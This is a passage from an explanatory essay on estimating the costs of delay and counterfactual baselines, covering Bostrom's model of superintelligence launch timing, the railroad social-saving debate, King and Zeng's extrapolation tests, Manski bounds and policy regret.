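When the risk falls quickly, the assumptions hardly affect the best time to launch. When it falls by 1% a year, changing the assumptions moves the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back again. Discounting has such a large effect because it shrinks the gain from a longer life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much.

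The recommended wait can be short even when launching is still dangerous. With all the assumptions in the table and progress of 10% a year, the recommended wait is 8.4 years, and the launch then carries a 21% risk that everyone dies. That risk is acceptable in the model because the alternative is near-certain death from old age.

People who agreed on every risk would also still disagree about the launch date. Someone with ten years left to live has an annual death rate of about 10%, which raises p* from 19% to 48% at the same rate of safety progress. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst-off shortens the best delay.

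### The case for a short pause late in development

The simpler model assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to fall fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. In his more detailed model, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

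The first 1.3 years of such a pause cut the risk almost in half, for example from 50% to 26%. The risk then falls by only 5% a year, reaching 20% after another five years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and 1.3 years, though it is about six years when the initial risk is very high.

The timing of a pause matters more than its length. A two-week pause that starts when the risk is 20% lowers it by 0.9 percentage points if the risk is falling by 70% a year, but by only 0.04 points if it is falling by 5% a year. At Bostrom's death rate, about 0.1% of people die during those two weeks. The benefit of the pause is therefore about nine times the loss in the first case and less than half the loss in the second.

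Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then slow down before deployment. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk of launching it starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until the system exists. If developers take the full five years and then pause for the optimal time, they launch after 5.8 years at a risk of 9.4%. If they could skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch at a risk of 10.5%. Skipping the five years is better in his model because people get superintelligence four and a half years earlier for about one more percentage point of risk.

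That comparison assumes researchers would progress just as rapidly during the pause even if they had skipped five years of preparation. If they need those years to learn which tests to run, hurrying would also reduce the benefit of the pause. Nobody has measured the rates of progress in either phase, so they are assumptions, like the rates of improvement in RAND's model of driverless cars.

A fixed pause is also cruder than a rule that ends a pause based on test results. In another version of the model, developers don't know the initial risk and run tests as they go, and a system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years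 and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI's promise to resume training once it trusts its safeguards is closer to such a rule than its two-week pause was, provided that bad results would keep the training stopped.

Bostrom doesn't claim that any real pause would work as well as the one in his model. Governments might impose a pause too early, when it achieves little, and find less support for a later one. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. He finds a pause more attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

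### Whose lives count

Bostrom's model counts only people alive now, so E(t) leaves out the later generations that human extinction would prevent from existing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argued that counting only living people determines the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, he wrote, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

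Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated position, so it is worth working out what follows from it alone. His earlier work took the opposite approach, arguing in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. Another commenter defended the new paper's focus by noting that people have fewer children than before and spend mostly on those already alive. Habryka answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. He said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those alive went on to have happy lives.

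Suppose the goal in Bostrom's model is changed to maximising the chance that humanity reaches superintelligence and survives it. Individual deaths are then no longer a reason to launch sooner, but the risk of extinction from other causes, such as a war or an engineered disease, is. If those causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best time to launch is when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + r), where r is the annual rate of safety progress. With progress of 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%, and the risk takes 29 years to fall that far from 20%, compared with a wait of eight months in Bostrom's version. The 0.1% figure is invented, and a higher one would shorten the wait.

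Counting future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality. If AI halves mortality, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people would want more caution about extinction.

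### What the launch is assumed to deliver

The conclusions of both models depend mostly on the medical benefits. If superintelligence extended the remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. He considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. When he discusses AI just short of superintelligence, he points out that new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. If the same were true after the launch, many people would die before the treatments reached them, with or without a pause.

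Better medicine could also arrive without superintelligence, and people would then lose much less by waiting. Bostrom tested a case in which death rates fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old while developers are still pausing. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grew from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to almost 15 when he also halved the discount rate to 1.5%. A LessWrong commenter proposed cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, as a safer gamble than a risky launch. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that almost nobody signs up for cryonics.

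In these models the worst outcome is death. The commenter cousin_it objected that AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse. Another commenter replied that the economic motive for servitude disappears when machines do all work better than people, although cruelty and the wish to dominate might remain. Giving servitude a value below zero would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

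Safety progress during a pause is also an assumption. Houlden notes that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer and that a pause should come with investment in safety research. If researchers have too little computing power or don't know what to work on, r is close to zero during the pause, and people forgo AI's benefits for almost nothing in return.

### Is the launch the right default?

Attributing 170,000 deaths a day to waiting assumes that a successful launch is the default. No one has built superintelligence, so people who die of old age today have not lost a treatment they could have had. If the default is the world as it is, people who die during a delay miss a benefit, while people who die from a failed launch are harmed by whoever launched it.

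Bostrom answers that the world as it is isn't safe either, so every available choice exposes people to some risk of death. He is right that the default makes no difference when ranking the choices by expected years of life, because subtracting the same baseline from every option doesn't change which has the highest E(t). But the default matters to anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. For them, a 20% chance of killing everyone is much worse than an equal number of expected deaths from ageing, and the model has no term for this difference.

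Jan Kulveit, another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected to the comparison with surgery because a patient can refuse an operation. He argued that the planner in Bostrom's analysis decides by adding up years of life and ignores what people themselves want, such as for their children to grow up or for the world to continue. Bostrom replied that a doctor can work out the odds without taking the decision away from the patient. That reply works for a patient who bears the risk alone, but a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused it.

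## When the comparison system never existed

Most of the baselines so far came from something observed, such as the same model in another harness, programmers in France or people driving on the same streets. The baselines in the models of delay did not, and neither does any baseline that involves a system nobody built. If no version of the alternative ever ran, no record can show that the baseline is wrong. The economist Charles Manski summarizes empirical inference as assumptions + data → conclusions. With no data on the alternative, the answer depends largely on the assumptions, and different assumptions can change it by a factor of ten, as they did when economists estimated what railroads were worth to the United States.

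### Fogel's America without railroads

In his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much the American economy of 1890 would have lost without railroads. He supposed that people would have moved their goods by wagon and boat instead, and he proposed a network of additional canals that nobody had built. His measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of moving the same goods without the technology:

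$$S=\sum_i q_i\,(c_i^{\text{without}}-c_i^{\text{with}})$$

Here qᵢ is the number of tons actually shipped on route i, and the two c terms are the costs per ton without and with railroads.

Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, gives the rates from Fogel's book. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, and each transfer between them cost 50 cents. Take an invented farm that is 10 miles from a railroad station and 40 miles from a river. A new canal would pass 15 miles away, with boats that charge the river rate:

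| Cost per ton | By railroad | By river | By new canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagon | $2.31 (10 miles) | $9.24 (40 miles) | $3.47 (15 miles) |
| Transfer | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Train or boat | $3.15 (500 miles) | $2.94 (600 miles) | $2.94 (600 miles) |
| Total | $5.96 | $12.68 | $6.91 |

The railroad saves $6.72 a ton compared with the river but only 95 cents compared with the canal. Boats were cheaper per mile than trains, so the railroad's advantage here is that it comes closer to the farm. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether engineers could have dug canals near farms like this one, and at what cost.

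Fogel put the loss without railroads at 2.7% of GDP and regarded this as an upper limit. If shipping a ton cost $6.72 more, some farmers would stop shipping and use their land and labour for something else, but only if switching cost them less than paying the extra $6.72. Holding shipments at their actual level therefore overstates the loss, as long as everything people stop doing was worth about what it cost.

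### From 2.7% to 27%

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured the effect on agriculture through land values instead. They calculated each county's market access, which is roughly the number of people it could trade with, counting distant people less:

$$MA_c\approx\sum_d \tau_{cd}^{-\theta}L_d$$

L is the population of county d, τ is the factor by which transport raises the price of goods between the two counties, and θ sets how quickly trade falls as that price rises. With a made-up θ of 4, a city of 100,000 people counts as 48,000 if transport adds 20% to the price and as 20,000 if it adds 50%. As the railroads spread, market access rose more in some counties than in others, and Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how land values responded. They then recalculated market access with no railroads at all. The lost land value was worth 3.2% of GDP,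 close to Fogel's figure despite the different method.

Both studies assumed that businesses already used the right amount of labour, materials and capital. Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped this assumption in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). In their manufacturing records, spending on inputs averaged only about 80% of revenue, which they take as a sign that factories produced too little. Possible causes include high markups and difficulty borrowing.

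In an invented example, a workshop could make one more cart from $80 of labour and materials and sell it for $100. The only bank in town would charge $17 in interest on the loan, leaving the owner $3. If shipping costs rise by $5, the owner doesn't make the cart. Under Fogel's method, the loss is $5, but the economy loses $20, the difference between the value of the cart and the resources needed to make it. The social saving is no longer an upper limit on the loss. Rotemberg points out in NYU's *Spotlight* that the argument even reverses, because the loss is larger the more people would have cut back on transport.

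The estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Loss without railroads | What it measures | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel | 2.7% of GDP | Higher transport costs, including the value of land that people would have abandoned | The goods that people ship |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | 3.2% | Lost value of farmland | The efficiency of businesses' use of inputs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, first case | 5.5% | Lost surplus of output over input costs, excluding the direct cost of transport | The US population |
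| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, second case | 27% | The same surplus | How well off workers are |

Adding Fogel's 2.7% to the 5.5% gives 8.2%, about three times his estimate. The loss rises to 27% if the population is also allowed to be smaller, on the assumption that fewer immigrants would have come to a country without railroads. The 27% is mostly the lost output of a smaller economy. It doesn't mean that the average worker's standard of living would have fallen by 27%, because the calculation assumes that workers would have been equally well off wherever they lived. Fogel's canals would have reduced the loss only from 27% to 24%.

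The records do support part of this work. Between 1860 and 1880, a county whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than another's had about 20% more growth in manufacturing productivity. But a comparison between counties can't give the national total, because some of the activity one county gained had moved from another. Hornbeck and Rotemberg needed a model of the whole economy to estimate that total, and they had to choose what to hold fixed. They also report intermediate cases, in which both the population and workers' welfare fall. No record from 1890 shows how many immigrants would have stayed away, although studies of how migrants respond to wages could make some of the cases more plausible than others.

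Anthropic's estimate of how much AI could raise productivity growth resembles Fogel's because it counts only the time saved on existing tasks. If businesses today also produce too little, and cheaper work would lead them to expand, the true gain could be larger than the estimate even if every time saving is correct.

### How far is the alternative from the data?

Before calculating an answer, analysts can check how much it will depend on their assumptions. Suppose the records show that cars have 2 crashes per million miles where the speed limit is 25 mph and 3 where it is 35 mph. One analyst assumes that each further 10 mph adds one crash per million miles, and another assumes that it multiplies the rate by 1.5. Both formulas fit the records exactly, but for a 65 mph limit the first predicts 6 crashes per million miles and the second about 10.

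King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved a general version of this. If two models g₁ and g₂ agree near the centre of the data, then at a point x they can differ by at most

$$|g_1(x)-g_2(x)|\lesssim (L_1+L_2)\,d$$

where d is the distance from x to the data and each L is the steepest slope of that model. The farther the alternative is from the data, the more room there is for disagreement. This is a limit on the disagreement and not a prediction of it. In the speed example the limit is about 15 crashes, and the actual difference is 4. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, since it assumes that the analyst chose the right model.

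King and Zeng's test asks whether the alternative lies inside the convex hull of the data. With two variables, the hull is the area inside a string pulled tight around all the recorded points. Imagine a driverless fleet with records from three kinds of trip: 25 mph streets in dry weather, 25 mph streets in rain of 10 mm an hour, and 65 mph freeways in dry weather. On a chart of speed and rain, the hull is a triangle with these points as its corners. A trip at speed v in rain w is inside it if v is at least 25, w is at least 0 and

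$$\frac{v-25}{40}+\frac{w}{10}\le 1$$

At 60 mph in 8 mm of rain, the sum is 0.875 + 0.8, or about 1.7, so the trip is outside. The fleet has driven at higher speeds and, on other trips, in heavier rain, but never both at once, so checking each variable separately would have missed this. At 45 mph in 4 mm of rain, the sum is 0.9, which is inside.

A point inside the hull can still be far from any record, so King and Zeng added a second measure. It divides the difference between the point and a record on each variable by that variable's range, then averages the results. For the trip at 45 mph in 4 mm of rain, the nearest records are the two dry ones. The trip differs from each by 50% of the speed range and 40% of the rain range, so the distance is 45%. Records from only the three corners would provide very little information about such a trip, even though it lies inside the hull.

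King and Zeng applied both measures to a standard question in political science, the effect of democracy. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside the hull, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects, but a hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside it. Researchers had been estimating the effect from 5,814 yearly records for individual countries. When King and Zeng switched every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, one at a time, only 28.4% of those records produced a case inside the hull.

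The test's result depends on which variables the analyst includes. An AI system with a new design has at least one feature that no recorded system has. If the analyst includes that feature, the system is outside the hull. Leaving it out may put the system inside, but only because the test no longer covers what makes the system new. Passing the test also doesn't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

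King and Zeng's *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) lists five responses when an alternative fails. Researchers can report the uncertainty, collect data closer to the alternative, find a theory strong enough to choose between models, test other predictions of the same theory, or ask a question closer to the data. The last is often the most practical. For example, "What if this company had tested this model for three more months?" is much closer to the data than "What if the whole industry had developed AI more carefully since 2017?"

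### Ranges instead of single numbers

Manski's response to missing evidence is to report every answer that the data allow. Suppose a company asks users whether its AI agent finished their task. 70% answer, and 80% of those say yes. The other 30% don't reply. Overall success is

$$P(\text{success})=0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times u$$

where u is the unknown success rate among the people who didn't reply. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall success is between 56% and 86%. The width of the range equals the missing share. Surveying a million more users would not narrow it if 30% of them also failed to reply.

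Assumptions about the missing users do narrow it, but each one can be wrong:

| Assumption about the missing 30% | Overall success | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% to 86% | Only if the replies themselves are wrong |
| They did no better than those who replied | 56% to 80% | Satisfied users may not bother to reply |
| They also did at least half as well | 68% to 80% | Users whose tasks failed may have left |
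| They did exactly as well | 80% | Success may affect who replies |

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Many researchers go straight to the last row because it gives a single number, a temptation Manski calls "the lure of incredible certitude".

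The range for a forgone gain is wider. In the hospital example from the start, doctors found 83 of 100 cancers with the tool they had. If nobody ever built the alternative tool, it has no results, and it could have found anywhere from 0 to 100 of the cancers. F is therefore between −83 and 17. The top of the range corresponds to the perfect tool in the hospital's table of alternatives. The records alone can't rule out that value, or even show that the alternative would have been better. Any narrower range depends on assumptions or on evidence about other tools.

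Some statisticians have found ranges like this too wide to be useful. Manski replies that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they can't draw a stronger conclusion. A range can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a hospital estimates that a new tool would change the number of cancers found per 100 patients by somewhere between −2 and +10. Buying the tool could mean finding up to 2 fewer cancers, while refusing it could mean missing up to 10. Manski recommends the choice with the smaller worst loss, which here is to buy.

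### How two theories of judges reverse the answer

Narrowing a range can give false confidence if the assumption behind it is wrong. In *Manski Bounds*, Tabarrok (2008) works through a study by Manski and Daniel Nagin of 13,197 young offenders in Utah. Of the 11% whom judges sent to residential treatment, 77% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the others. The difference could mean that treatment made offenders worse or that judges sent the worst offenders there.

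Manski and Nagin tried two theories of how the judges decided. In the first, judges choose whichever sentence makes the offender less likely to reoffend. In the second, judges send the highest-risk offenders to residential treatment whether or not it helps. Manski and Nagin then added the assumption that treatment works equally well in every court district, although districts use it at different rates. The table gives the results for offenders with at least two earlier referrals to the courts. Negative numbers mean that treatment reduces reoffending.

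| Assumptions | Effect of treatment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −65 to +35 |
| Judges minimise reoffending | −4 to +13 |
| Judges send the highest-risk offenders | −65 to +2 |
| Judges minimise reoffending; treatment works equally well in every district | +2 to +6 |
| Judges send the highest-risk offenders; treatment works equally well in every district | −62 to −11 |

The ranges in the last two rows don't overlap. An analyst who believed the first theory would report with apparent precision that treatment makes reoffending more likely, while one who believed the second would report from the same records that treatment prevents a good deal of it. The range of 2 to 6 points is the narrowest in the table, but it is no more credible than the theory that Utah's judges knew what worked and acted on it.

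Both sentences existed in Utah, so a trial could have settled the question by assigning offenders at random. Random assignment isn't possible when one of the systems being compared was never built.

### The world would have responded

The forgone gain depends partly on how people would have responded to the unbuilt AI system, so an analyst couldn't calculate it just from knowing exactly how well that system would have performed on every request sent to the actual one. Users would have sent different requests to a better system. Competitors might have released their own systems sooner, and regulators might have reacted to different incidents. Developers also learn from how people use a model, so later models would have changed too. For the railroads, the choice between 5.5% and 27% depends partly on how the analyst treats one such response, immigration.

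Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed formally what goes wrong when analysts ignore these responses. They studied a player who chooses an action Xₜ in each of T rounds and suffers a loss fₜ, which can depend on all the player's earlier actions. Computer scientists usually judge the player by regret, the difference between the actual loss and the loss from the best fixed action y. There are two ways to calculate it (for a player whose actions involve chance, both use average losses):

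$$\text{Standard regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$$

$$\text{Policy regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Standard regret compares the player's actual actions, X, with an alternative action, y, by scoring y on the history that X produced. This amounts to assuming that the player did y in every round while everyone else responded as if the player had done X, which Arora and colleagues call "not a feasible situation". Policy regret instead scores y on the history that would have resulted if the others had responded to y from the first round.

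Their main proof uses an opponent who never forgets the first move. Suppose the opponent is a regulator, and a company launches a product in month 1 without safety tests. The regulator bans the product for the next 99 months, whatever the company does, and the company loses 1 unit in each of those months. No action from month 2 onwards would have helped, so the company's standard regret is zero. Testing the product from the start would have avoided the ban, so its policy regret is 99. An analyst who scored a careful company on the careless company's history would conclude that skipping the tests had caused no loss.

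Because a single first move can matter forever, no strategy can guarantee low policy regret against every such opponent. Arora and colleagues found that if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the player can do better by repeating each action in blocks much longer than m, so that most of the losses in a block are responses to that action alone. The same reasoning applies to experiments. If users take two weeks to adjust to a new AI policy and each policy runs for 20 weeks, the old policy affects only the first tenth of the results. A two-day test would mostly measure habits left over from the old policy. But a longer test won't help with a response that never wears off, such as a new law or a competitor going out of business.

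*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. Standard regret remains a good measure when nobody responds to the choice, which is often nearly true of small decisions. One hospital buying a different scanner tool would not have changed vendors' prices or medical guidelines, but every hospital doing so might have. Adding up a thousand estimates, each for one hospital changing alone, therefore doesn't give the effect of all of them changing together. King and Zeng similarly considered reversing the United Nations' decision on whether to intervene in each of 122 civil wars, one at a time, and agreed with a critic that imagining all 122 reversed at once would be nonsensical.

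### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact for such an estimate to match. For example, they disagree about whether a fair coin that nobody tossed would have landed heads. On David Lewis's account, "it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the possible worlds most like ours in which someone tosses it. It lands tails in some of them, so the statement is false, and so is "it would have landed tails". On Robert Stalnaker's account, neither statement is true or false, although it is true that the coin would have landed one way or the other. On a third view, one of the two statements is true, but nobody can find out which.

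This dispute matters less than it seems for most forgone gains, because an analyst who defines F as a difference between average outcomes needs only probabilities. There may be no fact about whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused a serious accident if it had gone on sale in October, but all three views allow for a probability that it would have. The dispute matters more for blame or compensation, where people want to know whether one particular patient would have lived.

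Probabilities don't help when the alternative itself is unclear. In a well-known example, W. V. Quine supposes that the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. They could both have been French or both Italian, and there is no right answer until someone specifies one. "If the company had built a safer model" is incomplete in the same way. It could mean a less capable model released on the same date or an equally capable one released six months later, and users might forgo a gain under one reading and avoid a loss under the other.

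Historians who write about events that never happened commonly limit the choice of alternative by changing as little as possible. A world without railroads should still have steamboats, because removing the steam engine, which both used, would change far more than transport. The rule applies only to the starting point, since holding everything else fixed afterwards would repeat the mistake in standard regret. An early starting point also leaves more to guess. Americans began building railroads around 1830, so an 1890 without them would have had about 60 years to develop differently, and inventors might have worked harder on motor vehicles.

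The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule that allows only alternatives people are known to have considered at the time. For a company, this could be a launch date that managers discussed. The rule guards against hindsight but excludes good options that nobody thought of, and in research those options may account for the largest forgone gains.

### What to report

An analyst can't remove the assumptions from such an estimate but can make them easy to attack. Readers need to know exactly what the alternative was, whether it was feasible at the time, the range of possible answers and which assumption moves that range most. The analyst should also make a prediction that could turn out to be false. The biology safeguards that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 in June make a useful example, because the better classifier did not exist until August:

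| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Named alternative | Fable 5 launches in June with the classifier that Anthropic finished in August |
| Feasibility at the time | Possible only if Anthropic had started the work about two months earlier; waiting for it would have delayed the model for everyone |
| Range | For every 1,000 biology requests that the June classifier passed to an older model, between 0 and about 850 users got a worse answer than they could have had |
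| Assumption that matters most | How often the older model's answer was just as good |
| Prediction that could fail | Biologists' use of Fable rises after August compared with use in other fields |

The figure of 850 comes from the 85% fall in switches that Anthropic measured, and it relies on Anthropic's tests resembling real use. If biologists' use didn't rise, the loss was probably near the bottom of the range, although some biologists might have moved permanently to a competitor.

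When nobody ever builds the comparison system, researchers have to test another prediction that follows from the same assumptions, as King and Zeng suggest. Nobody will observe the United States of 1890 without railroads. But if market access raises productivity as Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate, a county that loses its railroad line should become less productive, and economists could check this where lines have closed. If productivity didn't fall, both of their estimates, 5.5% and 27%, would be in doubt. If it fell by the predicted amount, the estimated relationship between market access and productivity would be more credible, but the choice between the two figures would still depend on how many immigrants would have come without railroads.
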